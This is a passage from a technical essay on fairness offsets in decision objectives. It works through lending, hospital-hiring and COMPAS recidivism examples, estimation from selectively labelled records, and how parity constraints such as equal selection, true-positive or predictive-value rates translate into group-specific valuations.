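In the parental leave example, the gap is proportional to quality. People who don't take leave work 600 more hours, so they satisfy 600 more customers if they satisfy one an hour and 900 more if they satisfy 1.5. A constant deduction of 600 would leave the better workers with a third of their advantage.

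A constant can fail even when the number of places never changes, if the policy uses inputs other than the essential score. Suppose the second lender also sees applicants' incomes. A low income may now make someone with a score of 78 a borderline case, and a high income may do the same for someone with a score of 55. The gap is 6 percentage points among people who score 78 and 17.5 among people who score 55, but the constant subtracts 12.5 for group A in both cases, which is too much for its high scorers and too little for its low scorers. The same problem arises when there are several essential features, since many combinations of them can put an applicant on the borderline. An offset that varies with the gap, −g(T) · S, avoids this problem.

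### Hiring medical staff

Jørgensen and colleagues give a full example in which the objective itself contains a human bias. A hospital hires staff to maximise their performance rating after a year. The rating depends partly on how well their patients recover and partly on what their colleagues think of them, and the colleagues favour one group. With one of the sets of numbers that Jørgensen and colleagues use, the equations are:

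- Group: S is 1 for the favoured group and −1 for the other, with equal probability.
- How much the interviewers like the applicant: N′ = 1·S + noise.
- Medical qualifications: M′ = 2·S + noise.
- Colleagues' later evaluation: N = 3·N′ + noise.
- Patients' recovery rate: M = 4·M′ + noise.
- Performance rating: Y = 5·N + 6·M.

The noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The hospital sees S, N′ and M′ when it decides. It has no limit on places, so it hires everyone whose expected rating is at least zero. Jørgensen and colleagues treat the recovery rate M as the only essential feature.

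The size of the bias is the product of the effects along its path. Being in the favoured group raises the interviewers' liking by 1, which raises the colleagues' evaluation by 3 and the performance rating by 15. Being in the other group lowers the rating by the same amount. Among people whose patients recover equally well, the hospital therefore expects the favoured group's ratings to be 30 points higher, so S has value relative to M. Predicting the rating more accurately would not remove the bias, because the bias is part of the rating.

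Deducting 15S gives the new objective

Ỹ = 5N + 6M − 15S.

Substituting the equation for N shows that 5N − 15S consists only of noise, so once M is known, group membership gives no further information about Ỹ. The groups still differ in medical qualifications. The offset does not adjust for this difference, because the difference affects the objective only through the essential feature.

Under the original objective, the hospital hires applicants for whom 24M′ + 15N′ is at least zero. Under the new one, it hires those for whom

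24M′ + 15(N′ − S) ≥ 0.

The new rule compares how much the interviewers liked each applicant with the average for the applicant's group. Suppose an applicant from the favoured group has M′ = −0.5 and N′ = 1, and one from the other group has M′ = 0.5 and N′ = −1. The interviewers liked each of them exactly as much as the average for their group. The original rule gives them scores of 3 and −3 and selects the less qualified applicant, while the new rule gives them −12 and 12 and selects the better qualified one.

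The overall effect is modest with these numbers because the groups differ so much in qualifications. The hospital hires 4.5% of the disfavoured group, up from 1.3%, and 95.5% of the favoured group, down from 98.7%.

Some researchers apply the same kind of subtraction to the inputs instead of the objective. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) estimates how each input depends on the protected attribute and keeps only the part of the input that the attribute doesn't explain. In the hospital example, this would replace N′ with N′ − S and M′ with M′ − 2S. If the hospital kept the same weights, it would hire half of each group. But this removes the difference in medical qualifications as well as the interviewers' bias, and the hospital considers patients' recovery a legitimate basis for hiring. Adjusting the objective lets the hospital remove only the bias.

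Another alternative is *path-specific fairness*, which forbids group membership from affecting the decision along certain causal paths, such as the one through the interviewers. The new hiring rule meets this requirement when bias shifts every applicant's N′ by exactly the same amount, but Nilforoshan and colleagues regard such uniform effects as exceptional. When the shift varies between applicants, path-specific fairness has the same problem as counterfactual fairness, and their results suggest that the hospital could satisfy it only by ignoring the interviews. The offset still works in this case because it only has to cancel the average bias.

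### Choosing among fair objectives

Besides deducting 15S, the hospital could make its objective fair by giving everyone a value of zero or by ignoring the colleagues' evaluations. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest choosing the fair objective closest to the original. They measure distance by the expected squared difference between the two objectives under the policy that makes it largest. Since rejected applicants contribute zero to both objectives, that policy is to hire everyone.

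They look for the closest objective of the form w₁S + w₂N + w₃M. An objective of this form is fair only if w₁ = −3w₂, because the deduction must cancel the bias in however much of the evaluation remains. The following table compares the original objective, 5N + 6M, with some that meet this condition.

| Fair objective | Weight on S | Weight on N | Weight on M | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
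| Everyone worth zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,831 |
| Evaluations ignored | 0 | 0 | 6 | 475 |
| Bias deducted | −15 | 5 | 6 | 225 |
| Closest of this form | −15 | 5 | 7.48 | 47 |

To find the closest one, write N as 3S + e, where e is the part of the evaluation unrelated to group. With w₁ = −3w₂, the difference between the original objective and the new one is

15S + (5 − w₂)e + (6 − w₃)M.

Because e is unrelated to both S and M, the middle term can only increase the distance, so the best weights are w₂ = 5 and w₁ = −15. The last term can reduce the distance, because recovery rates are correlated with group. The covariance of S and M is 8 and the variance of M is 64 + 16 + 1 = 81, so the best straight-line prediction of 15S from M is (15 × 8/81)M, or 1.48M. Setting w₃ to 7.48 therefore cancels as much of 15S as possible. Jørgensen and colleagues also recover these weights from simulated hiring records.

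The weight on recovery rises because people with high recovery rates mostly belong to the favoured group, so they also tended to receive the extra 15 points under the original objective. The closest fair objective removes these points but returns some of them as a larger reward for recovery. The general formula does the same when it adds back E[Y | F], but it uses a curve instead of a straight line and reduces the distance to about 18.

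Restricting the search to objectives of this simple form matters because value-of-information fairness concerns only decisions. A hospital that knew M and hired everyone with a positive expected rating would change its decisions after learning S only for applicants with M between −2.5 and 2.5. One could therefore make the objective fair by adjusting the values of the few applicants in this range for whom group membership reverses the decision. This would affect about 2% of applicants and give a distance of only about 2, but it would leave the bias in everyone else's rating. The real hospital doesn't know M when it hires, so that bias would still influence its decisions.

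A stricter condition rules this out: the two groups must have the same expected value at every level of the essential features. Among objectives that satisfy it, the general formula gives the one closest to the original. *Oblivious Data for Fairness with Kernels* (Grünewälder and Khaleghi, 2020) similarly shows that, when there are no essential features, subtracting each group's average from its members' values of a variable gives the closest approximation that is uncorrelated with group membership.

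Even so, closeness to an unfair objective is a questionable goal. With a weight of 7.48 on recovery, the hospital hires 3.7% of the disfavoured group, compared with 4.5% when it simply deducts the bias. The difference is much larger with Jørgensen and colleagues' other set of numbers, where the bias is stronger and the original objective is 2N + M. The closest fair objective is then −48S + 2N + 4.06M, which raises the weight on recovery from 1 to 4.06. Under this objective, the hospital hires about one in 70,000 of the disfavoured group, compared with 4% if it deducts 48S and leaves the other weights alone.

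Both versions satisfy value-of-information fairness, so that criterion is no reason to prefer one over the other. But the hospital never thought recovery deserved four times as much weight. The increase comes entirely from trying to match ratings that the hospital knows are biased. If it objects only to the colleagues' bias, it has better reason to deduct that bias and leave the weight on recovery unchanged.

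## Estimating the offset from records of past decisions

The hospital's deduction of 15S came from equations that no real hospital has. An institution usually has to estimate the gap between groups from its own records, which contain outcomes only for the people it selected. For example, a lender learns whether someone repays only after making the loan. Researchers call such data *selective labels*, where a label is the outcome that a model tries to predict.

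An offset fitted only to people selected in the past can be badly wrong. Suppose the first lender, which needs to deduct 0.15 for group A, used to let loan officers decide which applicants with a score of 70 got loans. The officers lent to everyone in group A with that score, but they interviewed applicants from group B and lent only to the more promising half. In group A, 80% repaid. In group B, 75% of the chosen half repaid and 55% of the other half would have, so the rate for all group B applicants with that score would have been 65%. The lender's records cover only people who received loans, so they show 75% for group B instead of 65%, and the lender would deduct 0.05 instead of 0.15.

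The same problem affects tests of a model's accuracy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing credit models on approved applicants misrepresents the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Retraining on new data doesn't necessarily help. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one kind of applicant, and all of them succeed. Training on these successes pushes the model's single parameter to its highest permitted value, even if that value is wrong for the whole population.

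### What a correction requires

The usual correction is *inverse probability weighting*. If the lender funded one in four applicants of a certain kind, each of them counts four times, to stand in for the three it rejected. Let Z be 1 for people selected in the past and 0 for everyone else, and let π(X) be the probability of selecting someone with recorded characteristics X. Then

E[Y] = E[Z · Y / π(X)],

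so the weighted outcomes of selected people give the average for all applicants. The same weights give the average for each group at each level of the essential features, which is what an offset requires.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives the conditions for estimating the offset from records of past decisions. The institution must know π(X) or be able to estimate it, and π(X) must be above zero for every kind of applicant. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those selected and those rejected must also have the same expected outcomes.

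The interviews violate this last condition. The lender funded half of the group B applicants who scored 70, so weighting counts each funded applicant twice, which leaves their repayment rate at 75%. Liu and colleagues call what the officers learned "soft information" and give interviews, free text and unlogged history as examples. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), many existing methods assume that no such information influenced past decisions.

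Recording the officers' impressions wouldn't be enough here. The records would show that the less promising half had no chance of a loan, so that half would have no borrowers in it to give extra weight to. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is common, because the data never include outcomes for people whom experts find easy to reject.

An institution that optimises well creates the same gap in its own records. When the second lender funds half its applicants without an offset, it requires a score of 60 from group A and 70 from group B. To equalise the cut-offs at 65, it needs to know the difference in repayment between the groups at 65, which is 12.5 percentage points. But it has no group B borrowers who scored below 70. If it uses the difference at 70, which is 10 percentage points, it ends up with cut-offs of 64 for group A and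 66 for group B. Extending group B's line down to 65 would give the right answer because the line happens to be straight, but the lender has no data to check that.

### Recovering the hospital's offset from hiring records

Jørgensen and colleagues tested an estimation method on their simulated hospital, where all these conditions hold. They generated records of 10,000 applicants and had the hospital hire each one with probability

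0.1 + 0.9 · Φ(M′ + N′),

where M′ is the applicant's medical qualifications, N′ is how much the interviewers liked them, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. Even the least promising applicant has a 10% chance.

With the first set of numbers, this policy hires 96% of the favoured group and 14% of the disfavoured group. The people it hires from the disfavoured group are better liked than that group's average applicant, so data on hired staff alone understate the bias. Fitting a straight line to those data gives a gap in ratings of about 26.5 points at equal recovery rates, when the true gap is 30.

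The algorithm starts with *rejection sampling*, which randomly discards some of the hired people so that the rest are representative of all applicants. The simplest way is to keep each hired person with probability 0.1/π, where π is the chance they had of being hired. Someone who had a 10% chance of being hired always stays, and someone who was almost certain to be hired stays about one time in ten. Every applicant then has the same chance of being in the sample, π × 0.1/π = 0.1. This reduces about 5,500 hires to about 1,000.

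The algorithm then looks for an objective of the form w₁S + w₂N + w₃M, where N is the colleagues' evaluation and M the patients' recovery rate. It chooses the weights that minimise

K · L₁ + L₂.

To calculate L₁, the algorithm fits two linear models that predict the new objective, one from M alone and one from M and S together. L₁ is the sum of the squared differences between the models' constants and between their slopes on M, plus the squared coefficient on S. It is zero exactly when S has no value of information relative to M. L₂ is the average squared difference between the new objective and the original one. Without L₂, the algorithm could choose an objective that is zero for everyone.

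K starts at 1 and doubles until L₁ is no more than 0.0001. A small K leaves some of the bias. With exact averages in place of sample averages, K = 1 gives a deduction of only 12.4S. L₁ meets the limit after nine doublings, at K = 512, when the deduction is within 0.01 of 15S.

Jørgensen and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times for each of their two sets of numbers, with 10,000 new records each time. The ranges below contain the middle 90% of the estimates.

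| Original objective | Weight | Exact value | Average estimate | Middle 90% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5N + 6M | S | −15 | −14.98 | −16.98 to −13.03 |
| | N | 5 | 5.00 | 4.97 to 5.02 |
| | M | 7.48 | 7.48 | 7.29 to 7.69 |
| 2N + M | S | −48 | −47.99 | −50.43 to −45.50 |
| | N | 2 | 2.00 | 1.96 to 2.04 |
| | M | 4.06 | 4.06 | 3.89 to 4.23 |

(The published table has a minus sign before 4.97, which must be a misprint.)

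The estimates are right on average, but a real hospital has only one set of records. With the first set of numbers, one in ten estimates of the deduction is off by more than about 2, or 13%. A standard calculation gives a margin of about 1.8 either way for 1,000 records and 0.6 for 10,000. Much of the error comes from discarding most of the hires, and weighting all of them instead would make the estimate more precise.

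The simulation is also easier than a real case because the hospital chooses partly at random and uses only recorded variables, and because the true relationships are linear. If the hospital had hired exactly the applicants with a positive expected rating, as it does when it maximises the original objective, rejection sampling would have been impossible. Jørgensen and colleagues call this a simple example and list how to infer a fair objective from observed data in general as an open question.

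### When the conditions fail

An institution that makes no assumptions about the people it rejected may not even learn which group should receive the deduction. The lender with the interviews does not know how many of the rejected half of group B would have repaid, so the group's repayment rate at a score of 70 could be anywhere from 37.5% (if none would have) to 87.5% (if all would have). Group A's rate is 80%, so the right offset for group A could be anything from a deduction of 0.425 to a bonus of 0.075.

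Liu and colleagues show that such data can still be used to test whether the current policy is needlessly inaccurate or unequal. They assume that the policy was right about every person whose outcome is missing, which is the assumption most favorable to it. If another policy is still more accurate for both groups, with no larger difference in selection rates, then it is better whatever the missing outcomes were. The result applies to yes-or-no outcomes and requires some recorded successes and failures among every kind of applicant. An institution could use this test to reject a bad policy, but not to find the size of the offset.

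*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also chooses the policy with the highest worst-case welfare. Better estimates are available when there are no hidden factors. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) traces how econometricians moved from simple weighting to "doubly robust" methods, which combine weights with predictions of the outcome. Liu and colleagues use a method of this kind, in which small errors in the estimated selection probabilities have little effect on the result.

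Another approach is to predict the missing outcomes and treat the predictions as data. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, work out how this distorts the measured gap between two groups' average outcomes:

measured gap = true gap + r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀,

where r is the share of each group that the institution rejects and ε is the average amount by which it overestimates the rejected people's outcomes. Equal errors don't cancel out if the rejection rates differ. Without an offset, the first lender rejects 25% of group A and 75% of group B. If it overestimates the repayment rate of rejected people by 4 percentage points in both groups, the measured gap is 2 points too small.

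Valdrighi and colleagues also show why an institution can't avoid the problem by checking fairness only among the people it accepted. Suppose it wants people who would succeed to have the same chance of acceptance in both groups. Everyone in its sample was accepted, so the measured chance is 100% for both groups, however unfair the policy is. The algorithm Valdrighi and colleagues propose pools the people accepted under all earlier policies, weights them to resemble those the current policy rejects, and encourages some exploratory acceptances. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well as an algorithm that was given every outcome.

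Courts can't always experiment in this way. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) compare five ways of treating cases in which a judge denied bail, using Pennsylvania court records and three kinds of model. They also ask whether each treatment is legally legitimate, since assigning an outcome to a detained defendant means assuming what that person would have done if released. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes new methods for evaluating such systems and points out that the evaluation data for a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

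### Predicting rearrest with the COMPAS data

Jørgensen and colleagues also applied their approach to real data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

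Jørgensen and colleagues used the records of African-American and Caucasian defendants. The outcome Y is 1 if the person reoffended within two years, which ProPublica measured by new arrests. The decision D is a predicted risk between 0 and 1, based on age, sex, race, number of prior offences, COMPAS score and charge degree (misdemeanour or felony). The objective is −(D − Y)², so the best predictions have the lowest mean squared error, or Brier score. Since D is only a prediction, it doesn't affect whose outcome is recorded, and the study makes no correction for selective labels.

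They chose charge degree as the only essential feature because they thought it would be legitimate to use even if it were strongly correlated with race. The original objective fails the split-half test described earlier (p = 0.003). A model given race as well as charge degree did better, and it predicted a higher risk for African-American defendants than for others with the same charge degree.

To correct the objective, they added a penalty for predicting high risks for African-American defendants:

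−(D − Y)² − λ · D · S,

where S is 1 for African-American defendants and 0 for Caucasian defendants. They split the data into three parts. On the first 60% they trained models that used charge degree with and without race, and on the next 20% they chose the λ that minimised the value of knowing race. They then trained models with all the inputs on the first part, using the original and the modified objective, and compared them on the last 20%. They repeated this 20 times with different random splits. The table gives averages, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

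| | Original objective | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty λ | 0 | 0.27 (0.19–0.35) |
| Mean predicted risk, African-American | 0.56 (0.55–0.58) | 0.44 (0.40–0.48) |
| Mean predicted risk, Caucasian | 0.43 (0.40–0.44) | 0.43 (0.40–0.44) |
| Brier score | 0.205 (0.197–0.213) | 0.215 (0.202–0.228) |

A short calculation explains these figures. If an African-American defendant's true risk given the inputs is p, the expected loss from predicting D is

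p(1 − D)² + (1 − p)D² + λD = (D − p)² + p(1 − p) + λD.

Setting the derivative, 2(D − p) + λ, to zero gives D = p − λ/2, so the best prediction is the true risk minus half the penalty. With λ = 0.27, predictions for African-American defendants should fall by 0.135, but the reported fall is 0.12. The fall is smaller partly because predictions can't go below zero, so someone with a risk of 0.05 can't receive the full reduction. The fitted models also only approximate the best predictions.

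Moving a prediction away from p by λ/2 adds (λ/2)² to its expected squared error. If this happens to one group's predictions, the average loss over everyone rises by that group's share times (λ/2)². African-Americans make up 60% of the black and white defendants in ProPublica's data, so with λ/2 = 0.135 the Brier score should get worse by 0.60 × 0.135² = 0.011. The reported increase is 0.010. Predicting the average risk for everyone gives a score of 0.250, so the penalty removes a little over a fifth of the model's improvement over this baseline.

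The size of λ has a simple interpretation too. Among people with the same charge degree, the value of knowing race is

s(1 − s) · (g − λ/2)²,

where s is the African-American share and g is the gap in rearrest rates between the two groups. The best λ is thus about twice the average gap. When places are limited, only the gap at the cut-off matters, but here the average is the right figure because the penalty changes everyone's prediction.

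### What happens to the meaning of a prediction

The original predictions are meant to be *calibrated*, so that about 40% of people with a predicted risk of 0.40 are rearrested. The penalty breaks this calibration for African-American defendants. A modified prediction of 0.40 corresponds to a risk of about 0.40 for a Caucasian defendant but about 0.535 for an African-American defendant. A judge who read the modified prediction as a probability would therefore underestimate the African-American defendant's risk.

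If a court released everyone with a modified prediction below 0.5, it would release Caucasian defendants with a risk of up to 0.5 and African-American defendants with a risk of up to 0.635. It could make the same decisions by keeping the original predictions and stating the two cut-offs openly. This seems preferable because other people may need accurate risks, for example to plan how many places a support programme will need. Putting the offset in the objective for release, instead of the objective for prediction, would keep the value judgement separate from the forecast.

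### How much depends on charge degree

With the penalty, the average predicted risks of the two groups are almost equal, at 0.44 and 0.43, because charge degree explains very little of the difference between the groups. The original predictions differ by 13 percentage points on average, and the penalty implies a gap of 13.5 points among people with the same charge degree. λ would have been nearly the same with no essential features.

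Other choices would give a very different answer. ProPublica's tables show how many people in each COMPAS category had a new arrest:

| COMPAS category | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% | 6 points |
| Medium or high | 63% | 59% | 4 points |
| All | 51% | 39% | 12 points |

If the COMPAS category were the essential feature, the best λ would be about 0.10, and predictions for African-American defendants would fall by 5 percentage points instead of 13.5. Jørgensen and colleagues use the COMPAS score as an input, despite the controversy over it, because they think a fair objective makes it safe to use inputs that seem unfair on their own. But they don't treat the score as essential. They don't treat prior offences as essential either, although someone could argue for doing so on the same grounds they give for charge degree. A critic could reply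 that prior offences partly reflect where police patrol. The penalty could be less than half as large, depending on which features should count as essential.

### Sampling error and data errors

Even with charge degree as the only essential feature, λ ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 across the 20 runs, which corresponds to gaps of 9.5 to 17.5 percentage points. The runs differed only in how they split the same data. Each run chose λ on a fifth of the records, or about 1,200 people if the data set is the size of ProPublica's. With so few people, the standard error of the gap is about 3 percentage points, or 0.06 in λ, which is enough to explain the whole range.

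An institution that used all 6,000 or so records would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.05 either way. It should report this margin along with the offset, because using a λ at one end of the range would lead to noticeably different treatment of people than using one at the other. The margin doesn't cover errors from applying the result to another county or a later year.

Some data errors have little effect on the offset. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's two-year file wrongly included 998 people. ProPublica had not yet followed people screened after 1 April 2014 for two years, so it dropped those with no new arrest, but it kept those who had been rearrested. This raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error lowers the rate from 51% to 43% for black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. A model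 trained on the uncorrected file would make predictions that are much too high for both groups, but the gap between the groups' rearrest rates changes by less than one percentage point, so λ would hardly change.

### Outcomes that are biased by group

Errors that affect one group more than the other are more serious. ProPublica's data are based on arrests, so part of the measured gap may come from policing rather than behaviour.

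*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) models a similar error, in which an earlier decision maker recognised qualified members of a disadvantaged group only with probability β. The group's recorded success rate at each score is then β times the true rate. Suppose the second lender funds anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying, and its records miss one in ten of group B's repayments. Group B's cut-off score then rises from 70 to about 75, while group A's stays at 60. The lender may never discover the mistake, because it no longer lends to the group B applicants between the old and new cut-offs, whose repayments would reveal it.

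How this affects an offset depends on which features are essential. If the credit score is essential, the general formula subtracts whatever gap appears in the records at each score, so the two groups face the same cut-off whether the gap is real or a recording error. If true repayment is the essential feature, the offset should cancel only the error, and the lender has to know β to calculate it. A constant offset won't work, because the records understate group B's repayment rate by 4 percentage points at a score of 50 and by 8.5 points at a score of 80. The lender would have to divide group B's recorded rates by 0.9 instead.

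Biased outcome data also distort estimates of how much an offset reduces accuracy. The COMPAS penalty lowers predictions for African-American defendants by 0.135 and worsens the Brier score, but that score measures how well the model predicts arrests. Suppose that, compared with white defendants, arrest records overstate these defendants' risk of reoffending by b. The original predictions are then too high by b, and the modified ones are off by b − 0.135. If b is more than 0.0675, the modified predictions are closer to the actual risk of reoffending, despite their worse Brier score.

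Nobody can estimate b from the arrest records alone. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the same point about diagnoses, where observational data can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It suggests consulting experts in the field, running dedicated studies, or comparing the recorded outcome with other measures of the same thing. Obermeyer and colleagues made such a comparison between patients' costs and their chronic conditions. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that publishers of a data set explain how its labels were produced and warn users about any that depend on personal judgement or are proxies for something else.

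Adding more inputs doesn't solve the problem either, because when labels are biased, an input can help predict the label without helping to predict the behaviour it stands for. The number of police patrols in a defendant's neighbourhood, for example, might predict arrests well but not that person's behaviour, and a model trained on arrests would still use it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widespread view to the contrary, that extra data can only improve a model because the model will ignore whatever doesn't help.

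## Setting the size by a parity target or a stated preference

Value-of-information fairness determines the size of an offset once an institution has named its essential features. An institution that cannot agree on those features can set the size in two other ways. It can choose the result it wants, such as equal selection rates, and calculate the offset that produces it. Or it can state how much of its original goal it would give up to select more people from one group.

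### The offset inside an equal-selection rule

A *parity constraint* requires some rate, such as the share of applicants selected, to be the same in every group. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that such a constraint changes the objective, even though it doesn't seem to, because ruling out a policy amounts to giving it a utility of minus infinity. For the most common constraints, adding an offset has the same effect and changes the objective much less.

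Suppose a lender gains r − c from a loan to someone whose predicted chance of repaying is r. The prediction uses everything the lender knows, including the person's group. Let d be 1 if the lender funds the person and 0 if it doesn't, and let p_A and p_B be the two groups' shares of all applicants. The lender wants the average of d · (r − c) to be as large as possible, but it must fund the same share of each group. The standard method, due to Lagrange, puts a price t on the difference between the two shares and subtracts it from the objective:

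E[d · (r − c)] − t · (E[d | A] − E[d | B]).

One more loan raises a small group's selection rate by more than a large group's, because the increase is inversely proportional to the group's size, p_A or p_B. For a constant t, a loan to group A therefore contributes r − c − t/p_A to the objective, and a loan to group B contributes r − c + t/p_B. The lender funds people whose r is above a threshold, which is c + t/p_A in group A and c − t/p_B in group B.

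The right t is the one that makes the selection rates equal. The lender's policy then does at least as well on the old objective as any other policy with equal rates. This is because the term t adds is zero for all such policies, so the old and new objectives are equal for them, and the lender's policy maximises the new one.

When the goal is only to classify people correctly, selecting someone is right with probability r and rejecting them is right with probability 1 − r. The gain from selection is then 2r − 1, and the thresholds become

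1/2 + t/(2p_A) and 1/2 − t/(2p_B),

as Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness*, show. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had already proved that the best policy under such a constraint is a pair of group thresholds, but they did not work out where the thresholds lie.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, start from a penalty instead of a constraint. With a suitable choice of their cost parameter, their thresholds are c + λp_B for group A and c − λp_A for group B. These match the thresholds above if λ = t/(p_A · p_B). The gap between the two thresholds is λ, and their average, weighted by group size, stays at c.

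The second lender from the earlier examples has applicants whose chances of repaying are spread evenly from 60% to 90% in group A and from 40% to 85% in group B. With no limit on loans and two equally large groups, it funds anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying, which is 67% of group A and 33% of group B. To equalise the two shares, it needs t = 0.03, which moves each threshold by 6 percentage points, to 76% for group A and 64% for group B. It then funds 47% of each group.

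If group B made up only a fifth of the applicants, the thresholds would be 72.7% and 59.1%. Group B's threshold would move four times as far as group A's, because changing decisions in a small group affects fewer people.

Thresholds of 76% and 64% both correspond to a credit score of 66. The general formula for value-of-information fairness gave the same cut-off when the credit score was the essential feature. The results agree because the two groups have the same distribution of scores, so funding an equal share of each group means using a common cut-off.

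### Finding the price, and settling for less than parity

To find t, an institution first estimates everyone's chance of success in the ordinary way, then tries different values of t until the selection rates are close enough. A simple search works because raising t never increases group A's lead, and the institution doesn't need to retrain its model for each value. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, also give versions that resample the training data or train a model that penalises errors differently for each group. The second of these is closest to an offset, since it changes the objective and then optimises as usual.

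An institution can also tolerate some difference between the groups and use the smallest t that keeps the difference within its limit. Zeng and colleagues prove that each further reduction in the difference lowers accuracy by at least as much as the last. For the second lender, the loss from closing half the gap between the groups is a quarter of the loss from closing all of it. The first people to gain or lose loans are close to the original threshold, so exchanging them has little effect.

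The same pattern appears in real data. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) tests a method of this kind on Adult, a standard benchmark drawn from US census records. Tightening the disparity limit from 14 percentage points to 12 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, from 80.8% to 80.7%, while tightening it from 4 points to 2 lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. The paper also shows that limited data can lower accuracy further, because the institution has to estimate the thresholds as well as the predictions.

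An offset may not produce the selection rates that a constraint requires when many applicants have the same prediction. If the first lender, whose scores come in steps of ten, had money for 90 loans, it would fund everyone who scores 70 or more and have 10 loans left for people who score 60. With the deduction of 0.15 for group A, it would be indifferent between the two groups at that score. Equal selection rates require giving five of those loans to each group, but the offset gives the lender no reason to divide them that way, so it needs an additional rule, such as a lottery within each group.

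### Equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates

The *true positive rate* is the share of people selected among those who would succeed. Without a constraint, the second lender funds 71% of the people in group A who would repay and 41% of those in group B. To equalise these rates, it again attaches a price t to the difference. But a loan now affects the difference only if the person repays, so the expected effect is proportional to r. A loan to group A counts as

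r − c − t · r/q_A,

where q_A is the share of all applicants who belong to group A and would repay. A loan to group B counts as r − c + t · r/q_B. The thresholds are c/(1 − t/q_A) and c/(1 + t/q_B). As Menon and Williamson point out, the correction multiplies the predicted probability instead of adding a constant to it.

In practice, the lender changes what a repaid loan is worth. A parity target for the *false positive rate*, the share of people selected among those who would default, changes what a default costs. In the table, a repaid loan originally earns 0.30 and a default loses 0.70, so the threshold is 70%.

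| Rate made equal | Repaid loan, A | Default, A | Repaid loan, B | Default, B | Lowest chance of repaying funded, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | −0.70 | 0.30 | −0.70 | 70% and 70% |
| Selection rate | 0.24 | −0.76 | 0.36 | −0.64 | 76% and 64% |
| True positive rate | 0.23 | −0.70 | 0.38 | −0.70 | 75.2% and 64.6% |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | −0.95 | 0.30 | −0.53 | 76% and 64% |

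The thresholds in the last three rows are almost the same, but each row implies a different valuation of loans. A lender that equalises selection rates treats every loan to group B as worth 0.12 more than a loan to group A with the same outcome. A lender that equalises true positive rates treats only repaid loans to group B as worth more, and one that equalises false positive rates treats a default by someone in group A as almost twice as bad as a default by someone in group B. Few institutions that adopt a parity constraint would defend these valuations as stated. But a lender that rejects an applicant to meet the constraint is acting on the valuation, even if its aim is to equalise the rates and it sees the valuation as a by-product of the arithmetic.

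### Why equal predictive value needs a different form

Some people judge fairness by the success rate among those selected, or *positive predictive value*. When ProPublica criticised COMPAS for its unequal false positive rates, the tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that predictive values were the appropriate standard. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz work out how an institution would decide if it had to equalise predictive values across groups.

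This constraint can hurt the group it might seem to protect. With a threshold of 70% for everyone, the second lender's borrowers from group A repay 80% of the time and those from group B 77.5%. To equalize these rates, the lender has to be stricter with group B. Its best thresholds are 68% for group A and 73% for group B, which give a repayment rate of 79% in both groups. The credit-score cut-offs move from 60 and 70 to 58 and 72, further apart than without any constraint, and group B's share of funded applicants falls from 33% to 27%.

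The Lagrange term also has a different shape. Suppose the lender has settled on a common repayment rate v. A group meets the target if the average of r − v among its borrowers is zero, so the lender values a loan to that group at

r − c + k · (r − v),

where k is the group's own price. The added term depends on both the person's prediction and the target. If k is below −1, it even reverses the order within the group, and the lender prefers people who are less likely to repay.

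Baumann and colleagues show that this can be the best policy. In one of their simulations, a bank earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default. It has 20,000 applicants from a group that repays 39% of the time and 2,000 from a group that repays 60% of the time. If it must meet equal predictive value, the bank does best by funding people in the large group with at least a 37% chance of repaying, and everyone in the small group except those with more than an 84% chance.

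The bank rejects its safest applicants because the target fixes the repayment rate among borrowers at 56%. This also fixes the average value of a loan, so the bank only wants to make as many loans as it can. Funding the entire small group would give a repayment rate of 60%, which is too high, and rejecting the safest applicants lowers it to the target with the fewest lost loans.

A constant offset cannot produce this policy, because it adds the same amount for everyone in a group and so preserves their order within the group. It can reproduce the second lender's thresholds of 68% and 73% only because the constraint happens to preserve that order in that case.

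The full version of this standard, *sufficiency*, also requires equal success rates among the people rejected. Baumann and colleagues prove that the best policy under sufficiency passes over some stronger candidates for weaker ones in every group but one. An institution that wants to choose the candidates with the best prospects within each group must therefore usually give up sufficiency.

### Fixing the result or fixing the incentive

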